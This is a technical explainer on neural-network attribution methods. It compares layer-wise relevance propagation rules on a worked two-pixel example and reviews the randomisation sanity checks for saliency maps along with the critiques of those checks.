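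Here z⁺ is the positive contributions and z⁻ the negative ones. With α = 1 and β = 0, the rule discards negative contributions. On the two-pixel network, h1 receives the whole score of 2 and h2 receives nothing. The inputs to h1 are in the ratio 2 to 1, so the map is (1.33, 0.67).

With α = 2 and β = −1, inhibiting inputs get negative relevance. The rule then conserves relevance only if every unit has contributions of both signs, a condition that Gibaru and Nyiri say the literature leaves implicit. h1 has no negative contributions, so it passes on 8 points after receiving only 4, and the map becomes (1.33, 4.67), which adds up to 6 instead of 2. Gibaru and Nyiri fix this by letting the positive inputs of such a unit share exactly what it received. The map is then (−1.33, 3.33), which adds up to 2.

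The *bounded-pixel rule* is for the first layer only. It uses the fact that a pixel has a lowest possible value l and a highest possible value h:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ − l × wᵢⱼ⁺ − h × wᵢⱼ⁻) / (the same expression summed over the inputs) × Rⱼ

A pixel with a negative weight receives relevance for being darker than its maximum brightness. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 2. At h2, x1 is 2 above its minimum and x2 is 1 below its maximum, so they split h2's relevance 2 to 1. Black pixels can receive relevance under this rule, whereas gradient times input always gives them 0.

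| Rule | What it damps or discards | Where people use it | x1 | x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | Nothing | Mainly for comparison | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | Units whose inputs nearly cancel | Layers near the output | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| Gamma, γ = 0.25 | Negative connections, slightly | Convolutional layers, vision transformers | 0.61 | 1.39 | 2 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | Negative connections, by half | As above | 1.07 | 0.93 | 2 |
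| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | All negative contributions | Hidden layers after a ReLU | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1, repaired | Nothing | Convolutional layers | −1.33 | 3.33 | 2 |
| Bounded-pixel, with LRP-0 above | The sign of a first-layer contribution | First layer | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |

Most users combine several rules in one *composite*. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue-slide classifiers, used the epsilon rule with ε = 1 in the final classification layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers.

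### Conservation does not pick a rule

Five of the seven maps in the table differ from one another, yet each adds up to 2. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints, and they warned from the start that a decomposition that meets them is not unique and may not be meaningful. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) gives two extreme examples. One map spreads the score evenly over all the pixels, and the other gives the whole score to the first pixel. Both conserve relevance for every image and can be made without looking at the network's weights.

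The two-pixel network's behaviour helps to choose between (0, 2) and (1.33, 0.67). The network is locally sensitive only to x2 and also relies on it more than on x1, so the map from α = 1, β = 0, which is (1.33, 0.67), ranks the pixels in the wrong order by both measures.

A small change to the network shows where this error comes from. Suppose h2 is instead ReLU(x2). Its value is still 1 and the score is still 2, but the formula for the score is now (x1 + x2) − x2 = x1. Near this image, the score depends only on x2 in the original network and only on x1 in the altered one. LRP-0 gives (0, 2) for the original and (2, 0) for the altered network. The rule with α = 1 and β = 0 gives (1.33, 0.67) for both, because it never sends relevance to h2 and so the map can't reflect h2's input. In a large network this loss is spread over many units and is harder to see. It also affects whether LRP maps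 change when someone randomises a network's weights.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon and colleagues wanted to replace what they called a mainly heuristic choice of rules with a derivation. They start from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point by its value there plus, for each input, the gradient times the distance moved. If the reference is a *root*, an input at which the function is 0, only the terms for the individual inputs remain, and they can serve as relevances:

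Rᵢ = (xᵢ − rootᵢ) × (gradient for input i at the root)

Searching for a good root for a whole network is slow and can fail. Bach and colleagues also note that the nearest root may look identical to the original image, which makes the map uninformative. Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the search by expanding each unit separately, using a simple formula for its root.

The unit h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) shows how the choice of root determines the rule. Its value at the image (2, 1) is 1.

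- If inputs can take any value, the nearest root is (1.5, 1.5). Each pixel has moved by half a point, so each gets 0.5. In general this gives the w² rule, which shares relevance in proportion to the squared weights.
- If inputs can't be negative, the method sets the positively weighted inputs to 0, which gives (0, 1), and moves from there towards the image until the unit is about to switch on, at (1, 1). Only x1 differs from the image, so x1 gets everything. This is the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0.
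- If inputs lie between 0 and 2, the method starts from (0, 2) and reaches a root at (1.33, 1.33). The pixels get 0.67 and 0.33, as under the bounded-pixel rule.

The derivation gives a reason to match the rule to the range of values a layer receives. Pixels have a fixed range, and ReLU outputs are never negative. Montavon and colleagues prove that the resulting maps conserve relevance and contain no negative scores for networks with one hidden layer whose outputs are summed and whose biases are zero or negative.

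That proof has limited scope. As they say, a map without negative scores assumes that the model contains no contradictory evidence. Even the two-pixel network breaks this assumption, because it subtracts h2.

A deeper problem is that a hidden unit's relevance depends on more than its own value. Under α = 1, β = 0, the relevance of h1 is the whole score, h1 − h2, which equals 2 × x2 near this image. An exact decomposition would therefore give everything to x2. The rule instead treats the relevance as a fixed two-thirds of h1 and divides it according to h1's inputs, so x1 receives 1.33. Montavon and colleagues use a simplified "relevance model" because the true relation between a layer's values and the relevance in the layer above may be unknown in a deep network. The derivation justifies the rule for this substitute, so the quality of the map depends on how closely the substitute matches the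 network.

The roots also differ from unit to unit. Under the same rule, the root of h1 is a black image, (0, 0), and the root of h2 is an even grey, (1, 1). A reader can ask which baseline an Integrated Gradients map used, but a deep Taylor map has no single baseline. Nishankar and colleagues cite recent work by Li and colleagues, who found that the baselines implied by existing LRP rules disregard either the model's weights or the image's features.

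### What transformers break

The rules above split a weighted sum. Transformers contain three operations that are not weighted sums with fixed weights, and *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) derives a separate rule for each.

*Softmax* turns a list of raw attention scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Even if all N raw scores are 0, every output is 1/N, so part of each output comes from no input at all. AttnLRP treats this part as a hidden bias and lets it absorb relevance. If sᵢ is the i-th output and R′ᵢ is the relevance that arrives there, the raw score xᵢ receives:

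Rᵢ = xᵢ × (R′ᵢ − sᵢ × Σⱼ R′ⱼ)

*Products of activations* occur when the network multiplies the attention weights by the information held in each patch. The network computes both factors from the image, so neither is a fixed weight and relevance could be assigned to either. AttnLRP assigns half of the product's relevance to each factor, which is also the Shapley value when the baseline for both is zero.

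*Layer normalisation* subtracts the average from a list of values and divides the result by their spread. Doubling all the values leaves the output practically unchanged, so gradient times input sums to almost zero and more than 99% of the relevance is lost. Ali and colleagues proposed treating the spread as a constant and passing relevance straight through. Achtibat and colleagues later derived this fix from a Taylor expansion around zero, but expanded softmax around the actual input. Each choice is reasonable for its own operation, but the theory leaves a good deal of freedom in choosing the expansion point.

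A deletion test scores a map by removing image patches from most to least relevant, then in a second run from least to most relevant, and measuring the gap between the two class-score curves. A larger gap is better, and a random map scores about 0. On ViT-B-16, a standard vision transformer, AttnLRP scored 6.19, compared with 4.71 for KernelSHAP, 1.54 for Integrated Gradients and 0.80 for gradient times input.

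Most of this success came from the gamma rule, which is an older idea. Ali and colleagues' method, which holds the attention weights constant, scored 2.53 with the epsilon rule and 6.06 when Achtibat and colleagues switched it to the gamma rule. The new attention rules added only 0.13 to that. They made a larger difference in language models, where the scores on film reviews rose from 1.72 to 2.50. Achtibat and colleagues list adjusting γ for vision transformers as an open problem.

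Later researchers have tried to avoid writing new rules for every new network design. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) presents DynamicLRP, which attaches rules to 47 elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of to whole layers. LRP needs both numbers that go into an addition to split the relevance between them, but software for computing gradients doesn't store them because the gradient doesn't depend on them. DynamicLRP postpones the split, continues down the network until it finds stored values, and recomputes the missing numbers from them. Its rules covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 networks for images, text and sound.

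On ViT-B-16, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 in a deletion test with different settings. The scores match partly because Lee and Millan Arias tuned their rules to behave like AttnLRP. On VGG-16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77, compared with 1.69 for Zennit, an established LRP library. For additions, Lee and Millan Arias suggest splitting relevance in proportion to absolute size, so that in 3 + (−1) the first number gets three-quarters and the second gets one-quarter. Bach and colleagues had used this kind of split as their example of a rule that conserves relevance but is often unrealistic, because it gives every input the same sign, even those that count against the class.

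Nishankar and colleagues developed HiLRP for newer vision transformers, which progressively merge patches or restrict attention to small windows. HiLRP sorts the operations of these networks into four types: weighted sums, products of activations, normalisations and gates, and rearrangements of the data. Merging patches, for example, consists of joining several lists of values and taking weighted sums of the result. Each type has one rule that conserves relevance. Some networks still need additions to the scheme, including MobileViT, a hybrid with convolutional layers.

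When they applied AttnLRP to five such networks without these repairs, the total relevance fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew to several times the score. The maps still highlighted the right objects, since a map that sums to zero can peak in a sensible place, so anyone judging them by eye would have missed the fault. Checking the total takes one line of code and catches this error, but it can't show that a map with the right total is faithful.

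### The rules compared on the same images

Gibaru and Nyiri place the rules in one mathematical framework, drawn from optimal transport, the study of how to move quantities most efficiently. They picture relevance as a fluid that flows from the output to the pixels without gaining or losing volume at any hidden unit. A rule supplies a *reference*, the proportions in which each unit should divide its flow. They prove that, for a given reference, exactly one conserving flow matches those proportions, and that this flow is the LRP map. Choosing a rule therefore means choosing a reference, but they say the theorem does not establish which reference is right or guarantee a faithful map.

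They then compared the rules on VGG-16, including two new ones. The *activity-weighted* rule is an alpha-beta rule in which α is the unit's value divided by the largest value in its layer, so strongly active units send more relevance to the inputs that excite them. *Sinkhorn* propagation matches the reference along every connection at once, instead of one unit at a time.

| Rule | Score kept by biases | Negative share of the map | Deletion score | Relevance on the animal | Match between maps for the top two classes |
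|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 92% | 50% | 0.053 | 0.736 | 0.76 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 16% | 0% | 0.431 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| α = 2, β = −1, repaired | 32% | 20% | 0.431 | 0.855 | 1.00 |
| Activity-weighted | 10% | 0% | 0.419 | 0.785 | 1.00 |
| Sinkhorn | 9% | 0% | 0.329 | 0.642 | 1.00 |
| Random map | – | – | −0.001 | 0.577 | – |

The first three numerical columns come from 200 photographs of everyday objects, and the animal column comes from 200 photographs of cats and dogs. The last column is the rank correlation between two maps of the same photograph, one for the network's top-scoring class and one for its second-highest. Both maps show relevance without its sign.

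LRP-0 does badly on the deletion test, even though it is the rule that gave correct attributions for the small network. In its map of a photograph, the values change sign from one pixel to the next and largely cancel within a patch. The small network's gradient jumps at only one boundary, but VGG-16 has millions of ReLU units, so its gradient at a single point is a poor predictor of what happens when a whole patch is removed.

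The last column counts against every other rule. When the network labels a photograph as one breed of dog, these rules rank the pixels almost identically for that breed and for the runner-up. Gibaru and Nyiri explain that the choice of class enters the calculation only at the output layer. Such a map may show where the network recognised something, but it can hardly explain why the network chose one class over the other. The deletion test doesn't penalise this similarity, and Gibaru and Nyiri note that the test rewards maps that cover the object.

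They also tested ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network whose hidden values can be negative. The rule with α = 1 and β = 0 lost a median of 45% of the score because some units had only negative contributions and the rule could not pass their relevance on. With α = 2 and β = −1, the repaired rule conserved the total, but the absolute values in the map added up to a median of 21 times the score. Each unit with inputs of both signs can turn 1 point of relevance into 2 positive points and 1 negative point. This growth compounds from layer to layer, so a strong red patch in such a map may be mostly an effect of the network's depth. The two-pixel network already shows the growth, since the absolute values of −1.33 and 3.33 add up to 4.67 for a score of 2.

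On ConvNeXt-Tiny, LRP-0 no longer equals gradient times input. The two maps had a rank correlation of only 0.12, and LRP-0 did better on the deletion test, at 0.216 against 0.063.

### Choosing and tuning rules

There are good reasons to use a composite instead of one rule everywhere. Layers differ in what their inputs can be, which is the point of the deep Taylor derivation. They also differ in function. Montavon and colleagues argue that the top layers only have to determine which units represent the object, and that relevance reaching the lower layers is already assigned to units at the right location. In deep networks the gradient becomes so erratic that LRP-0 and the epsilon rule mostly pass on noise, which a rule that favours positive connections suppresses. The increase from 2.53 to 6.06 on ViT-B-16 is strong evidence that this helps on deletion tests. All these rules except Sinkhorn,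 which took 22 seconds per image, need little more computation than one backward pass.

Someone has to decide which combination of rules is best, and a convenient way is to check whether relevance falls inside outlines that people have drawn around objects. Tuning the rules this way makes the maps more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful to the network. If a network recognises horses by a watermark, this tuning favours rules that give the watermark little relevance.

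In the VGG-16 comparison, rules that did better on one goal did not always do better on the other. LRP-0 placed 74% of its relevance on the animal, well above the 58% of a random map, but was barely better than random on the deletion test. The rules with α = 1 and α = 2 tied on deletion, so choosing between them by their outlines would favour α = 2 without improving faithfulness as measured by that test.

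Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, found a similar conflict over where to read the map. They ran the gamma rule with γ = 0.25 on VGG-16 and stopped the backward pass at different layers. At the pixels, 61.5% of the relevance lay inside the object's outline, compared with 57.7% at a middle layer. But the middle layer did better when they deleted the highlighted pixels, scoring 2.255 against 1.918. The choice of layer therefore depends on which measure is used for tuning. The deletion score isn't a neutral test either, since a composite tuned on it will naturally do well on it.

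The same rule can rank pixels differently depending on its constants. Lee and Millan Arias also used the gamma rule, with γ = 130 in the convolutional layers, which makes positive connections count 131 times as much as negative ones. On the two-pixel network, γ = 0.25 gives (0.61, 1.39) and ranks x2 first, while γ = 130 gives (1.33, 0.67) and ranks x1 first.

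## Randomising the model or its labels: the original sanity checks

Different LRP rules produce different maps of the same network, and checking that the scores add up can't show which map is right. A randomisation test checks the more basic requirement that a map depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two such tests in 2018. In the weight test, researchers replace the network's trained weights with random numbers. In the label test, they train a second network on shuffled labels. In both, they compare the new heatmap with the one the properly trained network gives for the same image. If the two look the same, the map can't be used to find out what the network learned.

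### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet:

- Compute a photograph's heatmap with the trained weights.
- Replace the output layer's weights with random numbers and compute the heatmap again.
- Randomise the next block of layers down as well, and compute it again.
- Continue towards the pixels until no trained weights remain, which takes 17 stages.

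Randomising the output layer alone ruins the network's predictions, so a map that explains those predictions should change at the first stage. In another version of the test, "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised one layer at a time and left the rest trained, to find out which layers each map depends on. The two versions gave similar results.

They compared the maps with four measures. Two were rank correlations, one using the signs of the scores and one ignoring them. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows of the two maps. The fourth summarises the directions of the edges in each map as a "histogram of gradients" and correlates the two summaries. These gradients are changes in brightness across the map, not gradients of the class score.

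To calibrate the four measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all four measures came out at almost exactly 0. This is a low bar, because two maps of the same photograph can resemble each other just by containing traces of it, and a comparison with noise doesn't show how much resemblance to expect from that alone.

### Scrambling the labels

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. Because the labels no longer had any connection with the images, the network could only do this by memorising them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. Unlike a network with random weights, this one was fully trained, but it had not learned any real link between images and labels.

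They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a heatmap looks the same whether the model was trained on those labels or on the correct diagnoses, it doesn't explain how the scans relate to the correct diagnoses. Their published comparisons for this test use small networks trained on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images.

### Which maps changed

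The plain gradient changed in both tests. Grad-CAM's maps also changed, and with shuffled labels they became more disconnected. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that both methods pass, but the evidence for Grad-CAM is mixed, because on Inception v3 its SSIM stayed as high as that of the methods that failed.

Those were Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. In the weight test, their maps didn't change at any stage. For a network that estimates children's bone age from X-rays, Guided Backpropagation gave virtually the same map whether the weights were trained or completely random. With shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation's maps of digits changed visibly, but they still marked most of the digit as positive evidence, so a viewer could easily accept them as sensible.

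A bug in the original code exaggerated the failure in the weight test. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that the bug kept both methods' maps identical even after the early layers had been randomised. It may have affected the X-ray comparison too. But when Sixt and colleagues randomised the last layer of VGG-16, the Guided Backpropagation map still stayed the same, which is enough for the method to fail the test.

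Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients had mixed results. On Inception v3, their maps still showed the shape of a bird after several blocks had been given random weights, and the rank correlation with the original maps reflected this resemblance when the signs of the pixel values were ignored. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, because the maps no longer matched the originals on which pixels counted for the class and which counted against it. Someone judging the maps by eye could miss this change.

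### Why multiplying by the input preserves the picture

A linear model, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, shows why the bird remains visible. Its gradient map is the list of weights, so random weights make the map noise. Gradient times input multiplies that noise by the image, which gives a noisy copy of the image. Black pixels score 0 whatever the weights are, and black background fills most of an MNIST image. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a fixed image by random numbers instead of gradients, the image's structure dominated the result, especially when much of the image was black.

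Their paper has an error in its formula for Integrated Gradients on a linear model. For an image x and a baseline b, it gives the map as (x − b) × w/2. The gradient of a linear model is w at every point on the path, so the average gradient is also w, and the correct map is (x − b) × w. The extra half comes from a stray α inside the integral. For example, the model f = 3x scores 6 at x = 2 and 0 at a black baseline, so completeness requires the pixel to receive all 6 points, but the printed formula gives it only 3. The error doesn't affect the experiments, because rescaling every map before comparison removed any constant factor.

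*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeated the weight test on VGG-16 and newer networks. On VGG-16, LRP maps made with the epsilon rule had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the originals after all the layers were randomised. The epsilon rule is closely related to gradient times input, so multiplication by the image may explain part of that correlation.

### Edges from an untrained network

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness. It needs no training and doesn't use the classifier, so neither randomisation test can change its output. Adebayo and colleagues compared several heatmaps with an edge detector's output and found that those from Guided Backpropagation and its variants were the most similar. An edge-like heatmap of a bird traces the bird, so someone who already believes that the network recognises birds by their shape will probably take it as confirmation.

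Even a very simple untrained network can produce edges in a heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues analysed one with a single 3 × 3 detector. At each position, the detector multiplies a pixel and its eight neighbours by one weight each, adds the products and applies ReLU. The network's score is the sum of these outputs. A pixel away from the border contributes to nine positions, and its gradient is the sum of the weights that connect it to the positions where the detector's output is above zero.

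In an evenly coloured region, the detector is either on everywhere or off everywhere, so all the pixels have the same gradient. Near an edge, it can be on at some positions and off at others, which gives the pixels different gradients and makes the edge visible in the map. The plain gradient therefore shows edges here too, although it passes the weight test on large networks. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, but they don't prove it.

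### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a simple untrained convolutional network with enough detectors, the Guided Backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

The proof uses one small patch of the image and many detectors with random weights. A detector is on only if its weighted sum for the patch is positive, so its weights must at least slightly resemble the patch. Averaging the weights of all the detectors that are on cancels their random differences, and the result looks like the patch. An ordinary backward pass multiplies each detector's weights by a signal from the layer above that is as often negative as positive, so the resemblance cancels too and only noise is left. Guided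 Backpropagation keeps only the positive signals, so the resemblance doesn't cancel and the map reproduces the patch.

Small detectors make this much easier, because it takes fewer of them to reproduce a small patch than a whole image. An untrained network with 256 detectors of 7 × 7 pixels redrew a photograph of a cat, while an untrained network with 4,096 hidden units, each connected to the whole image, produced only noise.

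Training makes the copy less complete. The first-layer detectors of a trained network respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges disappear, and higher layers filter out more of the background. This leaves a clean outline, which Nie and colleagues call partial image recovery. The choice of class still hardly affects the picture. In VGG-16, any two units in the first fully connected layer, where every unit takes input from the whole layer below, send back almost the same picture, so choosing another class only mixes near-identical pictures in different proportions.

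Nie and colleagues checked this on 10,000 photographs by comparing maps for two randomly chosen classes. The plain gradient maps differed far more between the two classes than the Guided Backpropagation maps did. The researchers also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

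This explanation depends on ReLU, since Guided Backpropagation blocks negative signals only at ReLU units. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the tests to networks that draw boxes around objects. One of these networks, EfficientDet-D0, has no ReLU units, so Guided Backpropagation gives the ordinary gradient there. Its maps turned to noise when the weights were random, so the method can pass on one network and fail on another.

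### Why some LRP rules miss the upper layers

Changing the output weights of the two-pixel network shows a similar failure in LRP. If the weights change from (1, −1) to (1, 1) while the image (2, 1) and both hidden units stay the same, the score becomes h1 + h2 = 4. Near this image, the score was 2 × x2 and is now 2 × x1, so it depends locally on the first pixel instead of the second.

| Method | Map with output weights (1, −1) | Map with output weights (1, 1) |
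|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Gradient times input, LRP-0 | (0, 2) | (4, 0) |
| Guided Backpropagation | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| LRP, α = 2, β = −1, repaired | (−1.33, 3.33) | (4, 0) |
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | (1.33, 0.67) | (3, 1) |

With α = 1 and β = 0, the pixels' shares of the total change only from 67/33 to 75/25. All the other maps change a great deal. This includes Guided Backpropagation, because two hidden units are far too few for the averaging in Nie and colleagues' proof to work.

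Under the rule with α = 1 and β = 0, h1 always divides its relevance 67/33 between x1 and x2, and h2 gives everything to x1. The output weights affect only how much relevance each hidden unit receives. Neither amount can be negative, so the map is always a mixture of the patterns 67/33 and 100/0, and no choice of output weights can bring x1's share below 67%. LRP-0 also allows negative relevance, so it can subtract h2's pattern from h1's and give x1 nothing.

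Each extra layer narrows the range. Suppose we add two units above the hidden layer. The first gets three-quarters of its positive input from h1 and the rest from h2, and the second gets half from each. Relevance from the first unit reaches the pixels in a 75/25 split, and relevance from the second in an 83/17 split. Whatever happens in the layers above them, x1's share must be between 75% and 83%.

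Sixt and colleagues proved a general version of this. The shares in each layer form a matrix with no negative entries. The product of these matrices describes how relevance passes from an upper layer to the pixels, and each column is the pattern that one upper unit produces. As the number of layers grows, the product approaches a matrix of *rank one*, in which every column is a multiple of the same pattern. The upper layers can then change only how bright the map is. The theorem requires the layers' matrices to approach a limit in which no column is all zeros and every two columns have nonzero entries in at least one shared row.

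Real networks have a limited number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how close they come. They started two unrelated random patterns of relevance near the output, passed both back towards the input and compared them on the way using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns are identical apart from their overall size. They tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network on 200 images. For nearly all the methods with altered backward rules, including LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, the similarity reached at least 0.99. On the six-layer network, the median similarity for this LRP rule was above 0.999999.

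These maps miss the layers where the network makes its prediction. For one photograph, the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 gave almost identical VGG-16 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". When Sixt and colleagues compared maps for the correct class and a random class, the SSIM was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. This explains why Gibaru and Nyiri found matching maps for a network's top two classes. Sixt and colleagues suggest that researchers had overlooked the problem partly because the standard image collections show one kind of object per picture.

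Other rules only partly avoid this problem. The setting α = 2, β = −1 works well on the two-pixel network but still converges on deep ones. Larger values can prevent convergence, but they produce noisy maps. On VGG-16, maps from composites that use LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and an alpha-beta rule below them do change in the weight test, but mostly in the brightness of whole regions, while the fine detail stays the same. On ResNet-50, the composites did not solve the problem.

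DeepLIFT, which passes down not gradients but differences from a reference image, did not converge. It keeps separate totals for positive and negative relevance but lets each affect the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged, as their theory predicted. This is good evidence that separating the signs, or discarding one of them, causes the failure.

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) give a different explanation. They extend Nie and colleagues' averaging argument to LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, and argue that the averaging still occurs when the weights are random. To compare the two explanations, they set most weights in the upper layers to zero instead of randomising them. The maps lost much of their content, which they take as evidence against the rank-one explanation. This evidence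 is inconclusive, because removing that many weights may create the empty or non-overlapping columns that Sixt and colleagues' theorem excludes. In both explanations, the problem arises when a rule filters out negative values.

Even when the map stays similar, the calculation behind it may have changed. *Playing the Network Backward* treats relevance as travelling along routes from the output to the pixels, and measures how far these routes differ between the trained and the randomised network. They differed about as much as the routes in two unrelated random networks. But on ViT-B-16, maps made with α = 2 and β = −1 kept a rank correlation of 0.45 with the originals. A map shows only the sum of the routes that reach each pixel, and much of the information about the weights is lost in that sum.

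### What a pass or a failure means

Adebayo and colleagues intend a failed test to rule out a method for particular tasks, such as debugging a model, finding outliers in the data and explaining the relationship between inputs and outputs that the model learned. They generally advise finding out which changes leave a map the same, and rejecting the method if the task depends on noticing those changes. Later researchers dispute some of their verdicts, but not this principle.

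A method that fails these checks may still suit other tasks. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans in Alzheimer's disease. The disease affects the whole brain and local, low-level features are predictive, so a map that does not reflect the network's upper layers may do little harm.

Passing the tests proves much less than failing them. A program that draws fresh random noise for every map passes both, because its maps always change. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative. *GeoXplain* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own checks on Aurora, a weather-forecasting model. As more of Aurora's weights became random, its maps faded until they were almost blank. The blank maps differ from the original, but this may show only that the random network hardly responds to its input.

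The tests also have no agreed threshold for how much a map must change. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude in one place that every method passes the weight test on their object detectors, and in another that one of the detectors, Faster R-CNN, fails it. Randomising Faster R-CNN produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps, which raised their SSIM even though the pattern was unrelated to the objects.

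The choice of measure can reverse the result. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which tests a transformer for medical images, compares maps before and after complete randomisation. The model's built-in map appears to fail the test by cosine similarity, which stayed at 0.963. It appears to pass by patch ranking, because the rank correlation between its patches turned negative and the top 10% of patches overlapped hardly more than chance would produce. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth maps without negative scores, because such maps always point in broadly similar directions. For example, the maps (1, 2) and (2, 1) rank the two pixels in opposite orders, yet their cosine similarity is 0.8.

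## What the randomisation tests can get wrong

Adebayo and colleagues' tests count against Guided Backpropagation, and Sixt and colleagues' analysis counts against much of LRP. But in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that both methods beat gradient maps when tested by hiding the highlighted regions instead of randomising the network. They traced the conflict largely to the weight randomisation test, whose result also depends on how noisy the map is and on what the layers that were not randomised still do.

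### Noise lowers the similarity score

The weight test compares a map A from the trained network with a map B from the randomised one, and a low similarity counts in the method's favour. In each small window of the two maps, SSIM is:

SSIM = (2μAμB + C1) / (μA² + μB² + C1) × (2σAB + C2) / (σA² + σB² + C2)

The μ terms are the window's average values, the σ² terms are the variances, and C1 and C2 are small constants. The covariance σAB is positive when the maps tend to be high at the same pixels and low at the same pixels. Binder and colleagues prove that, for fixed averages and a covariance that isn't negative, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. The minimum is then at most:

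C2 / (σA² + σB² + C2)

Random noise has zero covariance with anything, so it achieves the best possible result.

Noise also makes a method that ignores the weights appear sensitive to them. Suppose its two maps are identical, with a variance of 0.01 in some window, so their covariance is also 0.01 and SSIM is 1. Now add separate random noise with a variance of 0.03 to each map. The covariance stays at 0.01 on average, but both variances rise to 0.04. With C2 = 0.0009, the usual value for maps scaled from 0 to 1, SSIM falls to 0.0209 / 0.0809, or about 0.26. Two maps of pure noise with the same variance would score about 0.01, which is the bound.

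Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference, so changing the measure doesn't remove the problem. If two unrelated maps average zero and have a mean square of 1, their mean squared difference is 2. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2 in the experiments, which Binder and colleagues read as a sign that the gradient behaves like noise in deep networks.

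The gradient still passes the test. The same network and image always produce the same gradient, and its erratic values are the network's real local sensitivities, which change with the weights. But lower similarity after randomisation doesn't mean that a method is better. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the map, but not as a way to rank the methods that pass.

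### What survives under random upper layers

The weight test randomises layers from the output down, so the lower layers keep their trained weights for most of its stages. If those layers don't respond to a pixel, randomising the layers above can't make the score respond to it. For example, if the two-pixel network had a third pixel connected to nothing, a faithful map would give that pixel 0 whatever the output weights were, so the maps before and after randomisation should agree there.

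Binder and colleagues left VGG-16 unchanged up to layer 12, randomised everything above it five times and made LRP maps with a composite of rules. Relevance stayed on the outline of a fish, on a face and hat, and on a golf flagstick, ball and hole. Lake water, skin and grass still received little. When they explained the summed activations of layer 12 directly, without the layers above it, these uniform surfaces already had little relevance.

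Units with high activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose a unit receives n large inputs and m small ones, every large input is at least K times every small one, and the weights are random with an average of zero. If the large inputs add up to a positive contribution, the probability that the small ones match or exceed it is at most:

1/2 − arctan(K × √(n/m)) / π

With K = 10 and equal numbers of large and small inputs, this is about 3%. It rises to 25% with 100 small inputs for every large one, so the effect is weaker when small inputs far outnumber large ones. The theorem covers a single unit. Binder and colleagues rely on experiments for whole networks.

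Some network designs, such as ResNets, preserve even more. Their skip connections copy values past a group of layers and add them back afterwards. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single late layer of ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores, and the LRP map barely changed. The relevance passing through the skip connection stayed practically the same. The relevance passing through the randomised layer changed a great deal, but it was too small to make much difference to the map. Since the network had changed only a little, a completely different map would have misrepresented it.

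The ResNet-34 result is a good objection to randomising one layer at a time, but it is weaker against the cumulative test, which starts by randomising the output layer. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that this first step reduced the accuracy of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 to about 0.001, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The lower layers still limit where relevance can go, but the class scores no longer resemble the originals.

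### How far this answers the rank-one result

Sixt and colleagues proved that, under some LRP rules, maps converge to one pattern whatever the upper layers contain. Binder and colleagues explain why a faithful map may keep some of its pattern when those layers are randomised. They don't explain why these LRP rules give nearly identical maps for two classes in the same trained network, where nothing has been randomised.

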